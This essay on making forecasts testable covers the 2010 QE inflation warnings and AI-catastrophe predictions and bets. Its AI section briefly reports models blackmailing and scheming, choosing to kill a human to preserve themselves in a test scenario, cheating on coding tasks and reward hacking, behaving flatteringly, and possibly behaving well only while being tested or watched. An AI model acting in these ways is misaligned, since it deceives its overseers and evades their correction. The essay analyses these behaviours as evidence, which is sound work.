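Whether half is the right amount depends on the probabilities. Suppose a signatory had given a 30% chance of high inflation within five years, and a supporter of QE had given 5%. The signatory then gave a 70% chance of no high inflation, and the supporter gave 95%. If high inflation did not come, someone who had trusted the two equally should now favour the supporter, but only by about 58 to 42. If it did come, they should favour the signatory by about 86 to 14. So one failed warning should reduce trust in a forecaster only a little. But if the two disagreed this much about ten unrelated dangers and none of them came, the odds would be about 21 to 1 in the supporter's favour.

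Nobody can do this sum for the letter, because "risk" could mean 2% or 60%. People who use such words often don't realize how differently others understand them. In 1951, US intelligence analysts reported that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". According to Econlib's extract from *Superforecasting*, Sherman Kent, who led the team, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. He was disturbed to find that a State Department official took the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked his own analysts, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

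Researchers can sometimes recover a number from a vague forecast afterwards. For *Revolutionizing the interviewing of alpha pundits* (2015), a research proposal, Tetlock's team took a vague remark about inflation risks by Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, and asked a panel what probability it expressed. The answers ran from 70% to 99%, with 85% in the middle. But these are the panel's guesses at what Summers meant, and asking him would have been much easier.

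To be testable, a forecast needs a defined event and a period as well as a probability. If a p(doom) has no event or period attached, nothing that happens next year can raise or lower anyone's opinion of it, however precise the number looks.

Asness did suggest when it would be fair to treat the letter's forecast as settled. Monetary policy would have to be back to historic norms, growth strong, and a normal number of people seeking and getting jobs, all without inflation. The other signatories offered less, but these conditions were still too vague. In 2019 unemployment was below 4% and inflation was still low, yet the Fed held several times as many bonds as before the crisis. Someone could have argued that policy wasn't back to normal, treated the forecast as still open, and then counted the inflation of 2021 as proof that it was right.

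A warning should also include signs that would make its author less worried before the forecast period ends. Asness wrote that everybody, himself included, had missed how little of the new money would circulate. He could have watched for that from 2010. The signatories could have said that they would halve their estimate if the money was still not circulating after two years. Their readers would then have learned something by the end of 2012.

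The threshold has to be set where the two sides expect different outcomes. Glasner (2014), in *Just How Infamous Was that Infamous Open Letter to Bernanke?*, explains that he supported QE because he thought it could raise inflation and so speed up the recovery. So some of the letter's opponents also expected prices to rise faster. If inflation had gone from 1.5% to 2.5%, Glasner could have called that a success for the Fed, and the signatories the inflation they had warned about.

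### Rewriting the letter

Someone who wants to make a vague warning checkable can go through these steps:

1. Choose a measure that someone else publishes, and name the exact version.
2. Set a threshold that the people who disagree do not expect the measure to reach.
3. Give a first and a last date.
4. Give a probability. If the warning is against some action, give a second one for what happens if nobody takes that action.
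5. Name some early signs, with a date for checking them, and say how far they would move the probability.
6. Decide what happens in awkward cases, such as price controls.

The signatories' sentence had two fears in it, inflation and a debased currency, and each needs its own forecast. The one about inflation might have read:

> If the Fed buys the planned $600 billion of bonds, there is a 30% chance that in at least one month from January 2011 to December 2015 the consumer price index (all urban consumers, all items, not seasonally adjusted) will be at least 5% higher than a year earlier. If it does not buy them, the chance is 10%. If most of the new money is still in the banks' accounts at the Fed at the end of 2012, and bond prices imply inflation below 2.5% over the following five years, we will lower the 30% to 15%. If the government imposes general price controls, the forecast is void.

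The percentages are invented because the signatories gave none. Inflation of 5% is well above what the Fed wanted, so Glasner and the signatories could not both have cited it as support. Five years is the longer end of Laffer's range. The unadjusted index is better here because the Bureau of Labor Statistics later revises its seasonally adjusted figures. Comparing a month with the same month a year earlier already removes most of the seasonal pattern.

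For the dollar, the signatories could have given a 20% chance that the Fed's broad dollar index would fall a fifth below its November 2010 level at some point in the same five years. The index measures the dollar's value against other currencies.

Both forecasts would have failed. Inflation got closest in 2011, when Murphy noted that it almost reached 4%. The dollar rose, and Ritholtz called it the strongest major currency of the post-crisis period in *Return of the Ever-Wrongs* (2019). Inflation passed 5% in 2021 and 2022, but that was more than five years after the deadline, so anyone who wanted credit for predicting it would have needed a new forecast.

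The 10% in the second sentence is the only part nobody could have checked, because the Fed did buy the bonds. It still has to be included because the signatories were asking Bernanke to stop, and if high inflation was equally likely either way, they had given him no reason to. Claims about what a policy causes are harder to test than claims about what will happen. Murphy pointed out that an Austrian could defend the failed forecasts by saying that prices would have fallen without the Fed, so it really had pushed them up. DeLong, one of his harshest critics, replied in the comments that this was exactly right, and that prices would have been some 10% lower without the Fed's actions. They agreed about the direction of the Fed's effect on prices, but the bet had still been worth making because Murphy had also said how high inflation would go.

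## Finding early tests for an AI catastrophe that nobody could report afterwards

In January 2016, anyone could look up the consumer price index and see that Caplan had won his inflation bet with Murphy. But if someone correctly forecasts that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2030, nobody will be alive in 2031 to confirm it. The record of extinction forecasts can therefore include failures but never a success, however good some of the forecasters are.

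Other kinds of AI catastrophe would leave witnesses. People who survived a mass death, or who lived on after losing control to machines, could confirm that somebody had warned them, but too late for it to be much use. A useful test has to check what the forecaster's theory implies about the years before the disaster.

### Whether the book predicts anything

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers no early test of the catastrophe it predicts. They co-founded the AI company Mechanize and say their critics think their work will destroy the world, so they are hardly neutral. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an example of a murderous superintelligence, but they think a theory of how training shapes AI should have consequences for existing systems. If it makes "no testable predictions about earlier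 systems", they write, it is "functionally unfalsifiable".

The closest thing to evidence that they found was in the book's online appendix, which lists six kinds of bad behaviour:

- Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 blackmailed, schemed and wrote worms (programs that spread from computer to computer).
- Several models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves, in an imaginary situation that Anthropic had set up.
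- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
- The chatbot Grok made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares think we should expect this behaviour if training gives AIs "alien drives", but not if it is easy to make AIs nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this behaviour is human (Hitler, for example, was a person) and that it is rare.

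Most chatbots are friendly most of the time, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider this "just not very much evidence", because companies trained the chatbots until they sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this doubt to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office is plotting to poison everyone. Nobody would believe that without a specific reason, and they think we should likewise assume a harmless explanation for the chatbots' friendliness by default. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we trust the cookies from long experience of people who bring cookies, hardly any of whom were poisoners, while nobody has any experience of AIs that could kill everyone and get away with it.

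The complaint is also inconsistent. Barnett and colleagues say the book's theory "would most naturally predict" that people would catch AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely, if ever, happens. If so, the theory does make a prediction, and the evidence so far is against it. Their better point is that Yudkowsky and Soares explain each new piece of evidence after it arrives and don't say beforehand what would count against them.

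Nobody agreed beforehand on what would make a behaviour alien, either. S.K., a user of the forum LessWrong who answered the essay line by line, points to GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which some Claude models share and people struggle to explain. This is a better example of an alien drive than blackmail, but S.K. also chose it after the behaviour had appeared.

Even a prediction made in advance does little to support a theory if everyone in the field would have made it. A reader commenting on Barnett and colleagues pointed out that researchers knew decades ago that AIs exploit badly designed rewards. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for heading towards a goal but not penalised for heading away from it, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Claude's cheating on coding tasks is therefore only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's theory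 over what ordinary researchers already believed.

### What the defenders say

Probably the best defence of the book is S.K.'s argument that no known AI could survive without people or seize power, so an AI with the goals that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would gain nothing by acting on them now. Another reader of the essay argued that some arguments about AI are logical, so it is silly to answer them by saying there is no empirical evidence. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers, a much more capable AI could presumably find it too, even if current ones can't. The same reader complained that when researchers get a model to behave dangerously in a test, people dismiss the test as a toy.

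Yudkowsky had already given a financial version of this defence. In *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), he imagines the spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. The spokesperson tells people to ignore theories and look at the fact that everyone who invested got back 144% of their money two years later. These returns don't show that the fund is honest, because a Ponzi scheme also pays its investors until it collapses. But someone who suspects fraud can ask for an audit of what the fund owns before then. The comparison would help Yudkowsky more if he could name a similar check for AI.

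He has also argued that it can be easier to predict an outcome than the steps leading to it. For example, anyone can predict that a top chess program will beat a human, even though nobody can predict its moves. Barnett called this a cop-out in an earlier online discussion. We can predict that chess programs will win because we have seen them win so many games, and a good player can see the program's advantage growing well before checkmate. Likewise, an astronomer who forecasts an asteroid strike can say where in the sky the asteroid will be next month. People who are nearly certain of an outcome can usually say something about the steps leading to it, even if they don't know every one.

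### Falsifiable compared with what?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has answered the complaint that such forecasts are unfalsifiable by arguing that a theory is falsifiable only in comparison with a rival theory. Suppose a dog is in a burning room, and one person forecasts that the fire will grow and kill it. If a second person expects the fire to go out, watching the fire will show who is right. But if the second person expects the fire to grow and the dog to survive somehow, the two forecasts match until it is too late to save the dog. The hopeful forecast is then just as hard to test as the gloomy one, so it makes no sense to reject only the gloomy one as unfalsifiable.

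Kokotajlo thinks it is fair to distrust people who, like fortune-tellers, avoid specific predictions. He thinks Yudkowsky's institute does better on this than the average intellectual, though not as well as some others who worry about AI.

Martin Randall, who took part in the same discussion, objected that falsifiability is asymmetric. If Jesus came again tomorrow, that would disprove the claim that he won't, but if he didn't come tomorrow, that wouldn't disprove the claim that he will someday. Kokotajlo replied that anyone who expects Jesus to return must give at least a tiny chance to tomorrow. So every day on which he doesn't return is slight evidence against the claim that he will, and enough such days would add up.

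Randall and Kokotajlo were using the word in different senses. Randall meant it in the usual sense, that an observation could flatly contradict a claim. Kokotajlo meant that an observation could change how much we should believe one theory relative to another. Bayes' rule shows that both had a point.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change a belief. Take two rival theories, A and B, and start with the odds between them. Then ask how likely each theory made the thing that actually happened:

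new odds of A against B = old odds × (chance of the observation if A is true ÷ chance of the observation if B is true)

Suppose the odds of A to B start at 1 to 1, and we observe something that had an 80% chance if A is true and a 20% chance if B is true. Dividing 80% by 20% gives 4, so the new odds are 4 to 1, and belief in A rises from 50% to 80%. If the observation was equally likely under both theories, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The 58 to 42 odds in the inflation letter example came from the same rule, with 95% divided by 70%.

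The rule settles part of the dispute about the book. Suppose there was a 90% chance of seeing serious misbehaviour by 2025 if AIs have alien drives, and a 60% chance if it is easy to make them nice. With these invented numbers, seeing the misbehaviour multiplies the odds of alien drives by 1.5, and not seeing any would have multiplied them by 10% ÷ 40%, or a quarter. Whatever the numbers, if seeing something supports a theory, not seeing it must count against the theory. So Yudkowsky and Soares can't use their six examples as support unless they accept that well-behaved chatbots would have been evidence against their theory. If Barnett and colleagues count friendly chatbots against the book, they also have to count unfriendly ones somewhat in its favour.

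### When quiet years count

Now take a disaster claim with no date. A forecaster says there is a 10% chance of the disaster each year, starting now, and a sceptic says it will never happen. An onlooker thinks they are equally likely to be right. A year has a 90% chance of passing without the disaster if the forecaster is right and a 100% chance if the sceptic is, so each quiet year multiplies the odds that the forecaster is right by 0.9. After ten quiet years those odds are 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35 to 1, and the onlooker's belief in the forecaster's claim has fallen from 50% to 26%. The table also shows what would happen if the forecaster had said 1% a year.

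| Quiet years | Belief in a 10% yearly risk | Belief in a 1% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 37% | 49% |
| 10 | 26% | 47% |
| 20 | 11% | 45% |
| 30 | 4% | 43% |

Randall is right that quiet years can never reduce the probability of the forecaster's theory to zero, whereas a single disaster would refute the sceptic at once. But quiet years are still evidence against the theory, as Kokotajlo says. How strong that evidence is depends on the yearly risk the forecaster predicts, so if a forecaster won't give one, nobody can work out how much thirty quiet years should matter.

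Someone who believes in a 10% yearly risk of extinction should think there is only about a 4% chance that humanity will survive the next thirty years. If it does survive, it seems reasonable to count that against the theory. Philosophers disagree about evidence of this kind, and someone could object that survival proves nothing because nobody could have observed anything else.

In other cases, years without a catastrophe are not evidence for either the forecaster or the sceptic. Suppose the forecaster thinks that the danger will begin only when AI can outwit all of humanity, and that this won't happen before 2035. She expects AIs to behave well until then because misbehaving would only get them retrained. The sceptic expects them to behave well because they are harmless. Both give each year before 2035 a 99% chance of passing without a catastrophe. Since 99% ÷ 99% is 1, the odds that the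 forecaster is right will be the same at the end of 2034 as they are today, if no catastrophe has happened. An onlooker who now gives her a 50% chance of being right should still give her 50% then, and the same holds for any other starting point, such as 2%.

If S.K. is right about present systems, Yudkowsky and Soares are roughly in this forecaster's position. They may still be right, but their near certainty has to come almost entirely from their argument rather than from experience. Once AIs can do enormous harm and get away with it, each further year without a catastrophe will count against their book, so its defenders should say now which abilities would show that AIs have reached that point.

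People may also be tempted to switch from a theory that is failing to one that nobody can test yet. Bayes' rule justifies some of this shift, but it also lowers the total probability of danger. Suppose someone gives 25% to a danger that has already begun, with a 10% chance of catastrophe each year, 25% to a danger that will begin much later, and 50% to no danger. After ten years without a catastrophe, these become about 10%, 30% and 60%, so the total for danger falls from 50% to 40%. Moving the whole 50% to the later danger would ignore the evidence from those ten years.

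### Finding something nearer to disagree about

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, looked for a nearer event on which their views differed. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal by the 2025 contest, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

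Yudkowsky and Christiano were betting credibility, which Christiano measured in bits. One bit doubles the odds in someone's favour. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn one bit, because he had given that outcome 16%, twice Christiano's 8%. If none did, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because his 92% was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%.

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level, as Willison (2025) reported in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. The model worked under the same rules as the human contestants, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no internet, and Christiano confirmed that the result counted.

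Before the contest, he had written rules for awkward cases in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet. For example, a company could not run a hundred systems and report only the one that won, or adjust its system after seeing the problems. While writing the rules, he noticed that he and Yudkowsky had never settled whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of 2025.

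Christiano had also said in advance how losing the bet would change his estimates. He would raise his chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his chance of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, from about 30% to 50%. But he thought the bet mostly tested a hunch about a field he had never worked in. He said it would also be reasonable not to change one's estimates much, since neither of them had considered the question very carefully.

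Winning a mathematics medal is weak evidence of what an AI would do with its abilities. Christiano and Yudkowsky had also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he could make some surprising predictions too. They found no clear-cut disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days".

Two of the book's critics, Barnett and Besiroglu, have made testable forecasts themselves. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), they disputed a claim that AI had a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. They offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of a list of milestones would happen by January 2026. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* reproduces part of the list, which included a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Barnett conceded in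 March 2023 and Besiroglu in December 2023, both more than two years before the deadline. Like Christiano, they had underestimated how fast AI would improve. The bet did not test their views on AI's dangers, so losing it doesn't show that those views are wrong.

### Why prepaid doomsday bets say little about belief

Some people have tried to bet on the catastrophe itself, with the sceptic paying first because nobody could collect afterwards. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan describes paying Yudkowsky $100 in early 2017. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if uncontrolled AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth then.

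*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a much larger bet. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that wants to halt advanced AI development. Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the group, must pay €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027. Colbourn had said that human-level AI was at most five years away and would then be about 90% likely to bring doom. Grilo guessed that the yearly risk of extinction was one in ten million.

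These bets work more like loans than measures of belief. If $100 becomes $200 in thirteen years, the interest is about 5.5% a year above inflation. Caplan calls his bet primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below that. Someone who borrows from a bank also has to repay the loan only if the world survives. So if Yudkowsky could borrow at a real rate below 5.5%, the bank loan would be the better deal whether he thought the chance of doom was 1% or 99%.

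Colbourn's terms amount to a loan at about 21% a year above inflation, and several people told him he would do better to borrow. He replied that he couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income, and that loans against cryptocurrency cost about 10% and might become more expensive. But his main reason for betting was to show how serious he was. That is a sensible reason to make a public bet, but it means we can infer little from the terms about how likely he thought a catastrophe was.

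We can learn little from them about Grilo's either. He calculated that he needed to get back at least 60% of the promised money to do better than investing in shares, and he expected to get about 90%. With a one in ten million chance of extinction each year, nearly all of the missing 10% must be the risk that Colbourn doesn't pay for some other reason. Colbourn could remove that risk by locking up the €20,000, but then he would have less money to use before the catastrophe he expects.

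### A bet on economic growth

Bets on economic growth avoid some of these problems because the winners can expect to be alive. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of one such bet, agreed in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 in total against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho.

MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% within a year at any time before the end of 2033. It normally grows by about 2%. The growth has to be measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. If statisticians ever start counting AIs as part of the population, the bet will still use the number of humans. At these odds, MacAskill's side should think that the chance is above 20%, and Moll's side should think that it is below. (This is only approximate,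 because money might be worth less to the winners in such a rich economy.)

Explosive growth would show that AI had become powerful enough to transform the economy, which many sceptics doubt, but not that it was about to kill anyone. Ordinary growth until 2033 would count against people who expect AI to transform the economy before it becomes dangerous, but hardly against Yudkowsky. In the discussion of the Olympiad bet, he listed a doubling of the world economy within four years, before the world ends, as likelier on Christiano's view than on his own. Yudkowsky and a sceptic could therefore both expect ordinary growth, and seeing it would not help anyone choose between their views.

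### What to ask a forecaster

Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gives near-term forecasts in a useful form. One is an 85% chance that an AI will score over 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of programming, by the end of August 2026. Another is a 60% chance that AIs will be meaningfully better than most trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events by the end of November 2026, and Khoja names a rival view that this would prove wrong. These forecasts are about what AI can do. Someone who predicts an AI catastrophe should also make some about how AI will behave, and these questions may help:

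1. What exactly do you expect to happen, by when, and with what probability? What would AI have to be able to do before the danger begins?
2. What should we see within two years if your theory is right that we probably wouldn't see if a well-informed sceptic is right?
3. How likely is that observation on your theory, and how likely is it on the sceptic's?
4. What will your estimate be in two years if we see it, and what will it be if we don't?

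If the forecaster has no answer to question 2, the next two years can't test the theory, and neither side should cite those years as evidence afterwards. If the forecaster would raise the estimate after seeing a particular event but wouldn't lower it if the event didn't appear, the answers to question 4 violate Bayes' rule.

Barnett and colleagues say that OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by finding problems and patching them. If patching keeps working, deception should become rarer. Suppose a forecaster sees a 30% chance that patching won't keep working and that more capable AIs will stray further from what their makers want. She puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% in that case and near zero otherwise, so her overall estimate is about 15%.

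She and a sceptic ask an independent institute to write a secret set of tests that tempt AIs to deceive people, and to run it on the leading models today and in December 2028. They agree on a 60% chance that the models will deceive more often in 2028 if her theory is right, and a 15% chance if patching keeps working. They don't go above 60% because AIs might recognize the tests and behave well in them. S.K. thinks leading models can probably do this already. If the models do deceive more often, her confidence in the theory should rise from 30% to 63%, and her estimate of catastrophe from 15% to 32%. If they don't, her confidence should fall to 17% and her estimate to about 8%.

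## Checking a mechanism step by step: why new money did not raise prices after 2008

If a forecaster explains how a disaster will come about, other people can check the explanation long before the deadline. Laffer's 2009 forecast could be checked this way, because he said that banks would lend out the Fed's new money, and anyone could look up how much banks were lending. The forecast still failed, so a specific mechanism doesn't make a forecast right. But one of the mechanism's several steps already looked doubtful when he wrote.

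### From reserves to prices

McAndrews (2011), in *Will the Federal Reserve’s Asset Purchases Lead to Higher Inflation?*, compared the argument to a pipeline with several sections. McAndrews, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, thought that all but one of them were sound. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. The Fed buys bonds and pays for them by creating reserves.
2. Banks use the reserves to make more loans. A bank makes a loan by adding to the borrower's account, so deposits grow.
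3. People spend the extra deposits.
4. The economy can't produce much more than it already does, so prices rise.

The textbook "money multiplier" says how large the lending step should be. If reserves earn no interest, banks will do what Laffer expected and lend until they need all their reserves to meet the legal minimum, which is a fixed fraction of deposits:

new deposits = new reserves ÷ required fraction

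In *Will “Quantitative Easing” Trigger Inflation?*, Garbade (2011) gives an example in which banks hold reserves equal to 5% of deposits, so $1 billion of new reserves supports $20 billion of new deposits.

Suppose the Fed adds $1 trillion of reserves, slightly more than the increase that alarmed Laffer, and the required fraction is 10%. The people who sold bonds to the Fed deposit $1 trillion. Their banks keep $100 billion as reserves and lend $900 billion. The borrowers spend that money, and the people they pay deposit it. Banks then keep another $90 billion and lend $810 billion. If this goes on for long enough, deposits grow by $10 trillion in total.

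Economists get from money to prices with the identity

MV = PY

where M is the amount of money, V is how many times a year the average dollar goes on newly produced goods and services, P is the price level and Y is the quantity produced. In round figures close to those for 2009, Americans had $8 trillion of money and spent $14 trillion a year, so V was 1.75. Adding $10 trillion makes M $18 trillion. If V stays at 1.75, spending rises to $31.5 trillion, and if production doesn't grow, prices end up 2.25 times as high. Spread over five years, that is inflation of about 18% a year, not far from the 20% that Murphy expected.

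The identity can't be wrong, and can't forecast anything, because V is defined as PY divided by M. The forecast comes from assuming that V will hold steady and that Y has no room to grow. The assumption about Y was already doubtful in 2009, with unemployment on its way to 10%. Garbade points out that when the economy has a lot of slack, extra lending mostly raises production. But the mechanism failed at an earlier step.

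### The banks kept the money

If banks lend out new reserves, the money supply should grow by more than the Fed's purchases. McAndrews compared the two from late 2008 to early 2011, measuring the money supply by M1, which consists mostly of currency and checking deposits. M1 grew by less than one dollar for each dollar the Fed spent on purchases, compared with ten dollars in the example above.

One likely reason is that on 9 October 2008 the Fed began paying banks interest on their reserves. Econbrowser's *Looking for an exit* (2009) explains that in 2007 a big bank would never have left spare money at the Fed overnight, because it could lend the money to another bank and earn interest. By 2009 the Fed was paying interest and the other opportunities were poor.

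Garbade compares QE to a swap of government debt. Suppose the Treasury borrows money for three or six months and uses it to buy back its own long-term bonds. The public now holds short-term government debt instead of long-term debt, and there is little reason to expect a surge in bank lending. The same would be true if the Fed bought the bonds and paid with short-term debt of its own. Reserves that earn enough interest are much like such debt, so QE is roughly the same swap. It can still lower long-term interest rates, but it doesn't leave banks with money they are eager to get rid of. Garbade adds that the comparison holds only if the Fed keeps the interest rate on reserves high enough, and that the Fed might be slow to notice if the rate was too low.

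Many people also didn't want to borrow. By March 2011, American consumers had reduced their debts by $1.03 trillion, or 8.2%, from the peak in 2008. When someone repays a bank loan, the deposit used to repay it disappears along with the loan, which can cancel out the deposits that the Fed's purchases create. (Some of the $1.03 trillion was debt that lenders had written off, and write-offs don't destroy deposits.)

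### What people could know in 2009

Some people found the broken step at the time, when it was harder to see. David Altig, research director at the Atlanta Fed, answered Laffer within a day in Macroblog's *Price stability and the monetary base* (2009). He compared the growth of the monetary base with the growth of bank loans and called the supposed connection "more than a bit of a stretch". He also said that banks would want to hold more reserves in future because reserves now earned interest, but admitted that he didn't know how much more.

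Laffer took M1's growth of about 15% a year as evidence that banks were already lending. But the Fed's purchases add to M1 without any lending, because the people who sell the bonds deposit the proceeds. Loan figures, which were public, were a better test of the lending step.

Krugman had criticized this kind of forecast even earlier. Milne (2009), in *Debunking the Inflation Myth?*, quotes his column of 29 May 2009, which said of banks and their extra reserves, "They're just sitting on them". He replied to Laffer a few weeks later. In *Stay the Course*, Krugman argued that the economy was in a liquidity trap, meaning that the central bank had cut interest rates as far as they would go. When short-term government debt pays almost nothing, reserves and cash are about as good an investment, so banks and households are willing to hold much more of them. Valdez (2009), in *Dont even think about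 inflation yet*, reproduced a passage in which Krugman said that a rising monetary base isn't inflationary in such a trap. He cited the United States in the 1930s and Japan more recently, where the base had grown a lot without pushing up prices.

So in the summer of 2009 there were two rival accounts of what would happen to the money.

| What to look at | Laffer's mechanism | Liquidity trap | What happened |
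|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' spare reserves | Banks use them up by lending | They pile up | They piled up |
| Growth of money compared with Fed purchases | Several times as large | Smaller | Smaller, at least until early 2011 |
| Short-term interest rates | Much higher in four or five years | Near zero while the slump lasts | Near zero in early 2014 |
| Inflation | Like the 1970s or worse | Low | Low |

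The row on spare reserves is the most informative, because many people expected low inflation for other reasons. The economist Scott Sumner, in TheMoneyIllusion's *The left is right for the wrong reason*, disagreed with Laffer and with many of Krugman's followers. He relied on the bond market, where investors showed no fear of high inflation even twenty years ahead. Henderson (2016), in *Being Paul Krugman means never having to say you’re sorry*, says he bet against Murphy because of bond prices, gut feeling and a belief that Bernanke would rein in the money supply if inflation went above about 4%. Inflation never rose that high, so Henderson won the bet, but his belief about Bernanke was not tested.

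### Finding the broken step and forecasting inflation anyway

By 2013 it was widely known that the lending step had failed. Martin Feldstein, who had chaired the president's Council of Economic Advisers in the 1980s, argued in Project Syndicate's *Why Is US Inflation So Low?* that inflation had stayed low mainly because the Fed paid interest on reserves that banks would otherwise have lent. But he concluded that investors were right to worry about higher inflation, because demand would eventually pick up.

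Krugman (2013), in *Been There, Done That*, made two objections to the idea that interest on reserves was holding back inflation. First, the Fed was paying only 0.25%, and if so low a rate could hold back all the inflationary pressure, there couldn't be much of it. Second, Japan had carried out large-scale QE without paying interest on reserves, and inflation had not surged there either. He added that he had predicted in a paper fifteen years earlier that even healthy banks would pile up reserves in a liquidity trap.

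The Japanese case seems to me a serious problem for Feldstein's diagnosis, but his forecast didn't depend entirely on that diagnosis. Whatever kept the reserves idle might have stopped doing so once the economy recovered. But he also needed a reason to think the Fed would then fail to respond, because it could always raise the interest rate it paid on reserves. Demand did pick up, yet inflation was still low in 2019.

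Other countries had much the same experience. Liberty Street Economics' *The International Experience of Central Bank Asset Purchases and Inflation* (2021) covers three other central banks up to the pandemic.

| Central bank | Growth of its balance sheet | Share of government debt it held at the end of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of Japan | Sixfold since the early 2000s | 43% |
| European Central Bank | About fourfold since 2009 | 24% |
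| Bank of England | Fivefold since before the crisis | 32% |

In all three places the amount of money per unit of monetary base fell sharply, and underlying inflation did not visibly rise. The proposed explanation is that banks lend when they can find creditworthy borrowers and make a profit, and extra reserves don't create such borrowers. The three cases aren't independent tests, because all three economies were weak at about the same time. The post came out in October 2021, when inflation was already climbing, and it warned that the lesson might not carry over if governments spent enough to raise demand.

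The second round of QE, which the open letter to Bernanke opposed, may have posed especially little risk of inflation. Reis (2016) argues in *Funding Quantitative Easing to Target Inflation* that American banks had all the reserves they could use by about 2011, and that adding more after that did not affect inflation, though the interest rate on reserves still did. Judging by the prices of contracts whose payouts depend on inflation, the first round of QE changed investors' inflation expectations, but later rounds had little or no effect on them. Cúrdia and Ferrero (2011), in *How Much Will the Second Round of Large‑Scale Asset Purchases Affect Inflation*, had estimated a moderate and delayed effect on inflation, with a lot of uncertainty, but even that was far from a debasement of the currency.

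### The warnings of 2021

During the pandemic the US government passed three spending packages: $2.2 trillion in March 2020, $0.9 trillion that December and $1.9 trillion in March 2021. Together they were about four and a half times as large as the 2009 stimulus, relative to the size of the economy. This time Summers was among those who warned of inflation, and he based his warning on simple arithmetic.

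In *Larry Summers, economist*, a mid-2021 interview on Noahpinion, Summers said that workers' incomes had been running about $30 billion a month below trend at the start of the year, and that the shortfall was shrinking, while the government was adding at least $150 billion a month. He added that households had saved about $2 trillion that they hadn't been able to spend, and that monetary policy was very loose. He had no formal model, and argued that models fitted to forty years without accelerating inflation were bound to underestimate the risk of it.

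Other estimates of the gap in demand were similar. CRFB's *How Much Would the American Rescue Plan Overshoot the Output Gap?* used official projections that the economy would fall about $700 billion short of its potential through 2023, and found that the $1.9 trillion plan could close that gap two to three times over. Krugman was less worried in *Cooling it on overheating*. He put the 2021 gap at around 4.5% of output and the plan at around 8%, but thought people would save much of the money. On his figures, the plan would overshoot if each dollar raised total spending by more than about 56 cents, so the argument was mostly about how much of the payments households would spend.

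Like Summers, Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, feared that employers would compete so hard for workers that wages would rise far more than usual, and that people would then expect high inflation and set wages and prices accordingly.

In March 2021, BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that Summers gave a one-third chance to each of three outcomes: accelerating inflation, perhaps with a stagnant economy; the Fed preventing that inflation by braking hard enough to bring the country close to recession; and rapid growth without inflation. In the later interview he still gave one third to sustained inflation, but he had replaced rapid growth without inflation with a downturn, and he didn't explain the change. He said he would have misjudged how inflation works if the economy grew by about 10% in total over 2021 and 2022 and, by the end of 2022, people didn't generally agree that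 there was an inflation problem.

A different forecast, made in September 2020, started from the lending step that had failed after 2008. In *Why the Fed Bond Binge Will Boost Inflation*, Steil and Della Rocca of the Council on Foreign Relations pointed out that banks' spare reserves had been falling since June while the Fed kept buying bonds. They took this to mean that banks were no longer hoarding the money, and predicted that core inflation, on the Fed's preferred measure, would reach 2% in February 2021.

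### Who was right for the stated reason

Core inflation passed 2% in March 2021, one month later than Steil and Della Rocca had predicted. They later presented this as a success in *How the Fed Bond Binge Predictably Stoked Inflation*, and their forecast of the date was very good. But they had also predicted "modest inflation" and said that fears of runaway prices were unjustified, and by March 2022 core inflation was 5.2%.

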